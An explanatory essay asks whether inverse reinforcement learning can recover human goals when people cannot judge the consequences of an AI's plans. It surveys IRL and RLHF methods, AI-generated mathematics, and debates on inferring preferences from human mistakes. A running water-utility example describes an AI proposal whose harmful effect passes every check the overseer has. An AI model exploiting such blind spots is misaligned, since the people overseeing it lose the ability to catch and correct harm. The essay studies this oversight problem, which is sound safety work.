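# Can inverse reinforcement learning work when people cannot understand the consequences of what an AI proposes?

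## The question, and four ways a proposal can be hard to judge

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a goal as a number to maximise, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high number. In IRL, the computer starts from behaviour, usually a person's, and searches for the goal that would explain it. AI safety researchers became interested in IRL because nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, but people's behaviour seems to reveal at least some of it.

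A person's choice is good evidence of what she wants only if she has a fair idea of what the choice will lead to. A patient who takes the blue pill over the red one reveals little about her goals if she doesn't know what either pill does. AI systems may come to propose plans whose consequences no person can work out, and it is an open question whether IRL could recover anyone's goals from how people respond to such plans.

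### States, actions and the rest

Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply, and the town's water manager is responsible for what it does. A *state* is a description of the situation at some moment, including the reservoir level, the pressure in the mains, the chlorine in the water and, in principle, the health of everyone who drinks it. An *action* is anything the system can do, such as opening a valve or raising a dose. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. "Start the second pump whenever the pressure falls below three bar" could be part of a policy. Researchers use a *reward function* to represent what someone wants. It assigns a number to each state or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones.

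The *overseer* is the person whose goals the AI has to infer and who judges what it proposes. Here, that is the water manager. A *proposal* is a plan the AI could carry out, together with the consequences the AI predicts.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function R(s) gives the worth of state *s*. Reinforcement learning takes R as given and looks for a good π. IRL starts with somebody's π, or samples of it, and looks for an R that would explain it.

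If the manager wrote R herself, she might award points for steady pressure and subtract points for electricity use and failed water tests. But she is bound to leave something out, and a system that maximised this sum would give no weight to whatever she omitted. The system instead records which repairs she orders first, which complaints she treats as urgent, and how much she will pay to avoid a day of brown water. It infers a reward function from this record and picks actions that score well on it. With luck, the inferred function also covers things she would never have thought to list.

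### Russell's three principles

The best-known statement of this hope comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell objects that nearly all AI research builds machines to pursue a fixed objective specified in advance. He compares the result to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that "everything" included his food and his daughter. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, quotes the three principles that Russell would put in place of the fixed objective. The first is that the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences as far as possible, and the second is that it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The third, that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior", commits Russell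 to something like IRL.

The second principle is partly for safety. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. A later section examines how far that goes. But the machine also has to learn what people actually want, and the third principle makes their behaviour the evidence. To use it, the machine needs an account of how a person's preferences produce her behaviour. Shah thinks such an account is extremely hard to get completely right. He adds that it might not have to be, because people could correct an uncertain machine as its mistakes came to light, though he does not think this is obviously enough.

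One of the difficulties in his summary is a simple example of the problem. Someone who asks a robot for a cup of coffee presumably believes that a place nearby sells it at a reasonable price. If there isn't one, the robot should come back and ask rather than walk hundreds of miles. To interpret the request correctly, the robot has to infer what the person believes as well as what she wants. Correcting a false belief depends on her being able to understand the correction, which is easy with coffee. If the robot tells her that the nearest café is a day's walk away, she understands at once and changes her mind.

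### Four cases

Proposals can be hard to judge in different ways, and IRL works better for some than for others. The water supply can illustrate each kind of difficulty.

1. The overseer follows the plan and can judge the result. The AI proposes to fill the upper reservoir at night, when electricity is cheap, and to let it drain during the day. The manager sees why this would save money, and next month's bill shows whether it did.

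2. The plan is opaque, but the overseer can judge the result. The AI proposes a timetable for forty pumps, the product of a search through millions of timetables. Nobody can explain why pump 17 should rest for eleven minutes at dawn. The manager can still run the timetable for a week, read the gauges and the bill, and go back to the old one if she dislikes what she finds.

3. The result looks fine, and the appearance misleads. The AI proposes a cheaper disinfectant. The water comes out clear, every sample at the treatment works passes, and complaints about the taste stop. The new chemical also dissolves lead out of the old pipes between the street and the houses, where nobody takes samples. The manager knows perfectly well what lead does to children. She would throw the proposal out if she knew about the pipes.

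4. The result involves things for which the overseer has no concept, or about which she has no settled view. The AI proposes to stock the aquifer under the town with designed microbes. They would clean the water for centuries, and over that time they would turn the rock and the water into a kind of living system for which no ecologist has a word. Or take a proposal with nothing exotic in it: ample water for the present residents and their grandchildren, in exchange for the slow loss of a marsh and a poorer supply three hundred years from now. The manager understands every word of that one. She has just never worked out how much people three centuries away should count.

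With the lead pipes, a single fact would settle the manager's mind. With the aquifer, no single fact would be enough, because she would first have to learn the concepts, and her conclusion might depend on who teaches them to her and in what order. Philosophers and AI researchers sometimes appeal here to a person's *considered judgement*, meaning what she would conclude after enough information, time and reflection. The manager's considered judgement about the disinfectant is easy to predict, but she may have more than one about the aquifer.

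IRL can learn from the manager's judgments in the first two cases. When she approves night-time filling, she is approving its consequences, so her approval is evidence that she likes them. The pump timetable needs only a little more care. The system should learn from her verdict on the week's results and ignore her first reaction to the timetable.

The inference goes wrong when the manager judges the disinfectant. Suppose the learning system starts by assigning equal probability to two hypotheses, that she cares about both clear water and lead, or that she cares only about clear water. It also assumes she knows what the new disinfectant does. On that assumption, a manager who minded lead would approve the proposal only by mistake, say 5% of the time, while one who didn't would approve it 95% of the time. When she approves it, the probability that she doesn't mind lead rises from 50% to 95%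 by Bayes' rule. If she approves a similar proposal the next year, it rises above 99%. More observations lead the system to assign a higher probability to something false, and it will choose later plans accordingly.

A system that allowed for her ignorance would do better. It would expect her to approve under both hypotheses, so her approval would leave the odds at 50–50. The system would avoid the false conclusion, but it would not learn which hypothesis is true. Even avoiding the false conclusion requires a correct model of what she believes, and working out how the system could get one is a large part of the problem.

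In the aquifer case, it is not even obvious what the AI would be trying to infer. If the manager has no attitude to the strange living system under her town, her past behaviour can't have expressed one. The AI could extrapolate from her views on marshes and reservoirs, but the result would depend on which extrapolation it chose, and nothing in her behaviour shows which one is hers. Whether IRL can work when people don't understand the consequences therefore depends mainly on how it handles misleading appearances and missing concepts or views, and less on opacity of the kind in the pump 17 case.

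### Why not refuse whatever one cannot follow

The simplest safeguard would be to reject every plan that people cannot understand. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described the drawback in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no human can understand. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good. Or they can refuse because they don't understand it, but if they always refuse for that reason, they permanently give up many things the AI could have done for them.

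How much they give up depends on how many of the useful plans are incomprehensible, which nobody has measured. The loss is some electricity for the pump timetable, but it might be much greater for a new medicine. Christiano gave two reasons to expect that people will face the choice anyway. First, developers compete, so those who go slowly and insist on understanding everything fall behind those who don't. Second, the abilities of AI systems are uneven. A system can be far beyond human understanding in one subject while it is still worse than people at many others, so the accelerator problem can arise well before AI matches people at everything.

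The rule can also forbid harmless plans and allow harmful ones. The pump timetable is harmless, but the rule forbids it because it is opaque. The disinfectant swap is allowed because anyone can follow "buy this chemical instead of that one", even though it has a harmful consequence that the manager doesn't see.

A more selective rule would have her accept opaque plans only when she can judge their results, which would let her accept the timetable. But to apply the rule, she has to know when she can judge the results, and the week's readings look equally good whether she is running a clever pump schedule or poisoning the older half of the town. Scoring proposals by one measurable consequence, as a company might by profit, has the same problem. Christiano had serious safety concerns about that approach too, and he preferred methods that would help people see why a proposal is good, which a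 later section covers.

### The mathematicians' version

The inscrutable physics argument was hypothetical in 2018, but mathematicians now face something close to it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased internal model. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

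Many of the papers are very hard for people to read. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of that colleague's favourite problems. But a mathematical argument can be checked without anyone understanding it. Along with the manuscripts, OpenAI published versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results have such a version. For these, a mathematician can be confident that the conclusion follows from the premises while having no idea why it does. The pump timetable could also be checked without being understood, but the check in Lean is unusually reliable.

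The rest of the release suggests how useful the gauge is. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others within a day of publication, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the larger part of the release, which has no Lean proof.

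Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians had in mind when they posed the problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet done so. A related mismatch had already appeared in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company published that September. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a real solution. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs.

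The same article describes a case in which the people in charge have so far declined to approve an AI's result. OpenAI says its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct.

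Mathematics is the favourable case because the formal statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, and specialists can read it and debate whether it is the right statement. The water manager has no equivalent. Engineers can test much of what the AI predicts by simulating the mains, putting gauges on the pumps and, if someone thinks of it, measuring the lead in water from the kitchen tap. These tests show whether the predicted result will happen, but not whether she would want it. To check that by machine, the engineers would need a precise statement of what she wants, which IRL was supposed to provide.

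## How current methods infer a reward function

To infer what the water manager wants, engineers need a record of what she did, a model of what each of her options would have led to, and a rule that connects her wants to her choices. That rule, the *human model*, specifies what a person with given goals would do, including how often she would get it wrong. IRL methods differ a good deal in their human models but much less in how they treat her knowledge, because they usually use the engineers' model of the world both to forecast what will happen and to represent what she expected.

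### Rewards that would explain optimal behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the person always acts optimally, which is the simplest model of human behavior. The algorithms apply to Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has states and actions, a table for each action with the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

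Ng and Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a formula. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is a list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action *a*, P_π is the table for the person's actual policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of starting in each state and following her policy. The inequality therefore means that she could never gain by trying a different action once and then returning to her policy. The engineers put in her policy and the tables and get back every R that satisfies the inequalities.

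R = 0 satisfies these conditions, because the left side is then zero. A person who cared about nothing would have no reason to behave differently from the manager. Ng and Russell called this kind of ambiguity degeneracy. They proposed using linear programming to find a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This choice is convenient, but the person's behaviour gives no evidence for it over the other candidates.

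*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows how to learn a policy without finding the correct reward function. The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state such as pressure, cost or chlorine level. This is written R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w holds their unknown weights. A policy's value is then the dot product of w and the total features the policy is expected to produce over time, with later features discounted. Two policies with the same feature totals therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

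Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a random policy. It searches for the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. The result is a policy, or a mixture of several, that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights the algorithm finds may not be the expert's.

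This guarantee doesn't require the manager to understand anything. If she blunders, the system does about as badly as she does. But people want AI systems to come up with better plans than they could carry out themselves, and matching the manager's totals gives no guidance on how to do that. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. Abbeel and Ng show that the system's shortfall is limited by the size of whatever the features leave out, which could be large if, for example, nobody lists lead in drinking water.

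Many different policies can produce the same feature totals, and so can many mixtures of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pick the distribution over behaviour that has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The idea is to assume no preferences beyond those needed to match the totals. When every action has a certain outcome, a path ζ then has the probability

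P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ is the path's feature totals, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The computer adjusts θ until the totals it expects equal the totals in the data.

Ziebart and colleagues inferred a reward function from the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks covered about 13,000 trips on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. From a fifth of the usable trips, the program estimated how strongly drivers favor or avoid each kind of road and turn. It then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips, given where each began and ended. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance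 with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route.

That improvement is modest but statistically significant. The researchers had no independent measure of what the drivers wanted, so they could only test prediction. Taxi drivers are also good subjects for IRL because they presumably know the roads.

### One choice, with numbers

A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had decided not to pick a single answer at all. Their method starts with a prior probability for every reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule each time the person acts. To do that, it needs the probability that she would take action *a* in state *s* if her reward function were R. In the notation most researchers now use, their formula is

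P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q_R(s, a))

Q_R(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses actions with higher Q_R more often than those with lower Q_R. The number β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best action.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning outputs a probability for each reward function. Computing these probabilities is slow because each candidate reward function requires solving a new planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir sped this up by moving through the candidates in small steps and reusing the previous solution. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that uses much simpler steps and also handles continuous spaces.

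Suppose a driver can reach the station in 12 minutes by motorway or in 8 minutes by back streets. The program considers two equally likely hypotheses, that she cares only about time or that she also dislikes back streets as much as 8 extra minutes. If each lost minute counts as −1, the motorway has a reward of −12 under both hypotheses. The back streets have a reward of −8 if she cares only about time and −16 if she dislikes them. With β set to 0.5, a driver who cares only about time takes the motorway with probability exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−4)), or about 12%. A driver who dislikes back streets takes it about 88% of the time. If she takes the motorway, the probability that she dislikes back streets rises from 50% to 88%. After a second trip by motorway, it rises to 98%.

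Now suppose she thinks the back streets are closed for roadworks, which ended last week. Like the manager's approval of the disinfectant, her trips are then no evidence of what she minds. The program still arrives at 98%, because it calculated Q from a map on which the back streets are open. The engineers compute Q_R from their own model of the consequences, so when they use it to predict her choices, they implicitly assume that she knows those consequences.

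Lowering β allows for more mistakes, but it doesn't solve this problem. At β = 0.1, each trip by motorway multiplies the odds by about 1.5 instead of 7.4, so the program reaches the same 98% after ten trips instead of two. The formula allows for random slips, which tend to cancel out, but a driver with a false belief makes the same mistake every morning. To account for that, the engineers would have to calculate Q from her beliefs instead of their own map.

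Russell's original definition of IRL, from 1998, is quoted by Ramachandran and Amir as the task of finding the reward function given measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of "the sensory inputs to that agent", and a model of the environment. The sensory inputs might have shown that the driver passed a "road closed" sign and never saw anyone take it down. But in the next sentence, Ramachandran and Amir restate the definition in terms of Markov decision processes and leave out the sensory inputs.

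Ziebart and colleagues criticise the same formula for a different reason. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. The formula treats her as choosing one turn at a time, so it predicts that she takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, although she has no reason to favour any of them. Their own formula compares whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. On the taxi data, this change raised the overlap between predicted and actual routes from 77.3% to 78.8% of the distance. However, both formulas use the same map and assume that the driver knows it.

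### Neural networks in place of a list of features

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) represent the reward function with a neural network, so nobody has to list the features by hand. Their method also doesn't need a table of transition probabilities. The program only needs to act in the environment and observe what happens.

It trains two things in turn. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. Fu and colleagues give the discriminator a fixed form,

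D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of taking the action. The network can only adjust f, and f supplies the reward. The policy trains to earn more of it, the discriminator trains again on the policy's new behaviour, and the cycle continues.

Different reward functions can lead to the same best behavior, and this ambiguity becomes important when the environment changes. Suppose a driver gets a bonus for reaching certain junctions and has to pay it back, adjusted for the discount, when she leaves them. Her best route stays the same. More generally, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* never changes the best policy, whatever function Φ is. So a program that infers her reward from her driving can't distinguish her real reward from one "shaped" in this way. If the program has tied those bonuses to particular turns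 and the city then rearranges its streets, using the shaped reward to plan can produce bad routes.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward that depends only on the current state and a separate term that absorbs the shaping. They prove that the method can recover the true reward up to an added constant if actions have deterministic outcomes and the true reward also depends only on the state. In their experiments, policies trained on the recovered reward did well in altered environments where earlier methods failed.

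Fu and colleagues used a trained policy as the expert in their experiments, rather than a person. They trained it on a reward function they had chosen, then gave the algorithm the expert's behaviour but not the reward function. This was a sensible way to test the algorithm, because they knew the correct reward function. But the expert had learned by practice in the same environment where it gave its demonstrations, and they did not test a demonstrator who misunderstood the consequences of its actions.

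### Comparisons as choices

Companies that build chatbots mostly ask people to compare answers, which is easier than writing good ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT, a person ranks several answers to the same prompt. The developers use the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good an answer is, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

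This is the same inference as before, with rankings as the behaviour. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write out the usual assumption. For answers a₀ and a₁ to a prompt *s*, the probability that the person prefers a₁ is

exp(r(s, a₁)) / (exp(r(s, a₀)) + exp(r(s, a₁)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If she ranks more than two answers, the model treats the ranking as a series of choices in which she picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Training adjusts r to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Zhu and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy IRL assumes the same kind of choice, and they analyse the two as one problem.

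Zhu and colleagues prove that if reward is a weighted sum of known features, the estimated weights converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, at least for the differences between answers that the comparisons cover. But they also show that a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward can still do badly, however much data there is, because the data may barely cover some answers and the estimates for those can be far too high. A pessimistic estimate, which lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered answers, provably avoids this problem under certain conditions.

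The "true" reward in these theorems is whatever drives the labellers' choices. Suppose labellers prefer a confident but wrong medical answer because they cannot check it. More comparisons will then bring the reward model closer to their mistaken judgement. Pessimism won't help if the data contain plenty of such answers.

The labeller also needs a different kind of knowledge from the taxi driver. In the simplest version of RLHF, r(s, a) is the worth of the answer itself, and there is no separate model of what happens next. That is reasonable for a joke, since the labeller can read the whole joke. But if the answer is a plan for the town's water supply, most of its worth depends on what happens after someone carries it out, which she has not seen.

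### More tasks, less ambiguity

Even when a person knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes, her behaviour leaves some doubt about what she wants. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would determine it. Behaviour in a single environment generally doesn't determine the reward function, and Amin and Singh distinguish between the reasons.

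Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 in every possible environment, so they differ only in units. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, and Amin and Singh show that it still does after any number of experiments of this kind. They do not require the algorithm to recognise this reward, because someone with no preferences could behave in any way.

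The remaining ambiguity comes from a gap in the evidence. If the town's cheapest pump is also its quietest, the manager's preference for it doesn't show whether she wants to save money or let the neighbours sleep. The engineers can find out by watching her choose somewhere with a cheap, noisy pump and an expensive, quiet one. Each new environment adds inequalities that rule out more reward functions. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, also helps resolve the ambiguity when the agent chooses with some randomness, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

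Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) turn the idea into a procedure in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the reward in each task into a part that applies to everything the person does, such as concern for health or the law, and a part specific to the task, which the AI knows. In one version, the AI chooses the tasks. It lets her stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero, and adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays, the state's value plus this adjustment must be at least zero, and if she leaves, it must be at most zero. The AI then changes the adjustment and repeats the offer, halving the range of possible values for the state each time.

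Ten rounds locate a value between −1 and 1 to within about a thousandth. The same ten rounds can cover all the states, since each demonstration shows what she would do in every state. The known bonuses also provide a unit of measurement. They keep a zero reward from explaining all behavior, because someone with no preferences of her own would follow the bonuses.

In the other version, the AI is given the tasks and proposes a policy for each. The person looks at the proposal and demonstrates a better policy only if the AI's falls short by more than some tolerance ε. Each correction rules out some of the remaining reward functions. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of corrections is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), where *d* is the number of unknown values.

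Both versions need tasks that the person can perform or judge. She has to know what a state is like to decide sensibly whether to stay in it, and she has to notice that a proposal is bad before she can correct it. Amin and colleagues say that if she overlooks a fault, "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake". This may be reasonable for slightly inconsiderate parking, but it is hard to accept for lead in the drinking water. If she overlooks the lead, the AI will receive no correction and will go on to propose similar things.

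More tasks can still help if they let the manager judge the bad consequence in a simpler setting. For example, the AI could offer her two glasses of water labelled with their lead content and learn how much she would pay to avoid lead. It could then apply that weight to the disinfectant without asking her to follow the chemistry. For this to work, the AI has to know which settings are simple enough for her. The method fails for consequences that can't be presented so simply, such as the slow transformation of an aquifer.

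### Inferring the goals of language models

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models, inferring the reward function of the model instead of a person. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how a trained model balances competing goals. It starts from the view, citing Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) and Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), that RLHF is itself a kind of IRL because it infers the objectives implicit in human behaviour.

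Murthy and colleagues used short stories from an earlier study of polite speech in people. In one, somebody has baked a cake, and the story includes the speaker's rating of it out of five stars. The language model then chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". They assume a Boltzmann-rational speaker with three goals: to be informative, to make the listener feel good, and to appear to strike a particular balance between the two. They infer the weight of each goal from the model's choices.

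The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all of them are now old. Versions that reasoned before answering favored information over kindness more than versions that didn't. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected direction, and by more than they had shifted people's. Murthy and colleagues also followed two smaller open models through eight training runs. The weights moved most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm.

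These are weights on goals that the researchers had written down in advance, and they cover only one narrow kind of conversation. The researchers tested the weights by predicting choices they had held back. The average squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random, which is a weak baseline.

The researchers treat knowledge more carefully than most IRL work does. The story specifies what the speaker thinks of the cake. They also asked each model separately whether each phrase fitted each rating, and used its answers in the formula instead of assuming that it shared their understanding. This was feasible with only five ratings and eight phrases, but a plan for a town's water supply has far too many consequences to ask the manager about each one.

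| Method | Evidence | Output | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's constraints | Her whole policy, or samples of it | Reward functions that make her behaviour optimal | The long-run consequences of every action |
| Feature matching | Her feature totals | A policy about as good as hers | Nothing for the match itself, but enough to do well if the match is to be worth having |
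| Maximum-entropy IRL | Paths she took | Weights on listed features | What every available path involves |
| Bayesian IRL | Her actions in particular states | A probability for each reward function | What each action is worth, apart from random slips |
| Adversarial IRL | Demonstrations, plus practice in the environment | A reward network | What her actions lead to in that environment |
| Reward models | Comparisons between answers | A network that scores answers | How good each answer is, including the results of acting on it |
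| Repeated IRL | Demonstrations or corrections over many tasks | Her general reward function, or a limit on the number of corrections | The best action in each task, or whether a proposal falls short |
| Polite-speech model | A language model's choice of phrase | Weights on three goals | The speaker's opinion, which the story supplies, and the meaning of the phrases, which the researchers check |

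## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

Every autumn, the town's water manager puts off cleaning the filters until residents complain about the taste. An AI that studied her record could conclude either that she minds complaints but not dirty filters, or that she wants clean filters and procrastinates. If the first is true, an AI working for her should wait for the complaints, as she does. If the second is true, it should send in the cleaners in September. The methods in the previous section mostly treat mistakes as random slips, but if her delay is a mistake, it is one she repeats every autumn. To choose better than she does, an AI has to decide which of her habits are mistakes.

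### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015, Christiano isolated this difficulty by assuming away all the others. He imagined an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI must "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem*. He thought it was wide open, and very hard even for an imaginary person who makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

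The table perfectly predicts the manager's behaviour, including what she would do if the reservoir ran dry and what she would say if asked about her priorities. An AI that consults it can do exactly what she would do, which includes leaving the filters dirty until October. Greater accuracy, which improves most machine learning models, can only bring this AI closer to imitating her. To do better than she does, the AI has to separate what she was trying to achieve from the ways she fell short, and discard her failures. This is why Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair".

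Predictive accuracy can't show how to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, because it only measures how well a model of both together predicts behavior. One manager might care only about complaints, while another cares about dirty filters but procrastinates until someone complains. If the first complaint comes in October, both will call the cleaners then.

Christiano accepts that IRL works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, as the Pittsburgh taxi drivers did. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, because he doesn't think people are rational agents with some noise added. He sees the brain as many interacting processes built by evolution. If there is a principled answer to what it is optimising, he thinks it is probably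 something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue for them. He also thinks progress in cognitive science might only reveal that the question isn't well defined.

### Cannell's case for more data

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who follows machine learning and neuroscience, disagreed with Christiano in an online exchange. He thought the problem was relatively easy once the AI had unlimited data and computation. He argued that a human mind is some kind of reinforcement learner with some utility, or reward, function. He described a generic agent of this kind in four lines of mathematics: a world model that predicts the next state, formulas for the value of actions and states, and a rule to take the action with the highest value. A computer could search through all such agents for the one that best predicts human behaviour. Engineers could then keep its utility function and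 give it a better world model, and the new agent would pursue the same goals more competently. Cannell first guessed that the whole program would take about a hundred lines. He wasn't worried about the assumptions built into those lines, because he expected the data to outweigh them.

He proposed a test with Atari games. One system would learn to copy the recorded play of human experts, while another would apply IRL to the same recordings. The first should copy the experts' errors and stop improving at about their level. The second should infer that the experts are trying to score points, and outplay them. In a variation, the experts would also follow a rule such as not killing any other character, and the researchers would check whether the system had learned the rule as well as the goal of scoring points.

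Christiano agreed that the IRL system would probably beat the copying system. But he expected most existing methods, perhaps all, to converge on what he called the modal human policy, which does whatever the expert does most often in each situation. Suppose that experts jump left at a certain ledge 70% of the time, although jumping right earns more points. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 fits these proportions if jumping left is worth 0.85 more than jumping right. The AI therefore infers that left is better and jumps left every time. It avoids the experts' occasional mistakes but repeats any mistake they make more than half the time.

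The AI could avoid this if it strongly preferred simple reward functions. "Points are good" is simpler than "points are good, and so is jumping left at this ledge", so the AI might treat the jumps to the left as errors. Christiano thought this could produce optimal play in Atari. However, the AI would have to accept a simpler reward function that fits the data less well, whereas Cannell wanted the data to determine the reward function. The approach also depends on the experts having a simple goal, and few goals are as simple as getting a high score.

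Christiano also objected that the part of the program labelled "utility function" need not contain the person's values. The search selects programs that predict behaviour well, and the best way to predict people is to model the quirks of human thinking directly. Cannell's format allows this. For example, the "utility function" could be a rule that predicts what the person will do and awards a point for doing it. This fits her behaviour perfectly, but an agent that maximises it will imitate her, however capable it is.

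Cannell conceded that his four lines didn't separate the world model from the utility function. He suggested training the world model first, on data in which nobody acts, and limiting its size to roughly that of the brain's cortex. He thought later versions would probably need increasingly detailed models of the brain, and by the end he suspected that IRL, "if taken all the way", would require reverse-engineering the brain. Christiano worried that this would get very complicated and that the resulting systems might not keep up with AI built by more direct methods.

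Cannell also argued that the contents of the model don't matter as long as the agent does what people want better than the experts do. Anyone can check this in an Atari game by looking at the score, but the water manager's record doesn't include one.

### Wants and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of Christiano's objection. In the paper, a person's *planner* is whatever turns her goals into behaviour, including all her skills and biases. A planner p takes a reward function R and outputs a policy π, so p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the AI already knows her policy and her environment perfectly, so its only task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

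Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it, take any R and any π, and let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π. Unless the AI assumes something about the planner, a person's behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

That planner is silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual remedy for silly explanations, preferring the simplest one that fits (Occam's razor), doesn't help here. Suppose when residents report brown water, the manager can flush the mains or wait for the water to clear. She flushes by day and waits at night. Most people would guess that she wants clear water and is too tired to act at night. The table compares this guess with four other explanations.

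| Explanation | Reward for flushing and for waiting, by day | Reward for flushing and for waiting, at night | Her planner | What an AI with this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The natural guess | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Takes the higher reward by day, always waits at night | Flush day and night |
| She wants nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Flushes by day and waits at night, whatever the rewards | Anything |
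| She wants exactly what she does | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Takes the higher reward | Copy her |
| She hates everything she does | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Takes the lower reward | Do the opposite of what she does |
| The natural guess, reversed | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | Takes the lower reward by day, always waits at night | Never flush |

All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. In the third, which Christiano described, she gets a point for whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows *degenerate*.

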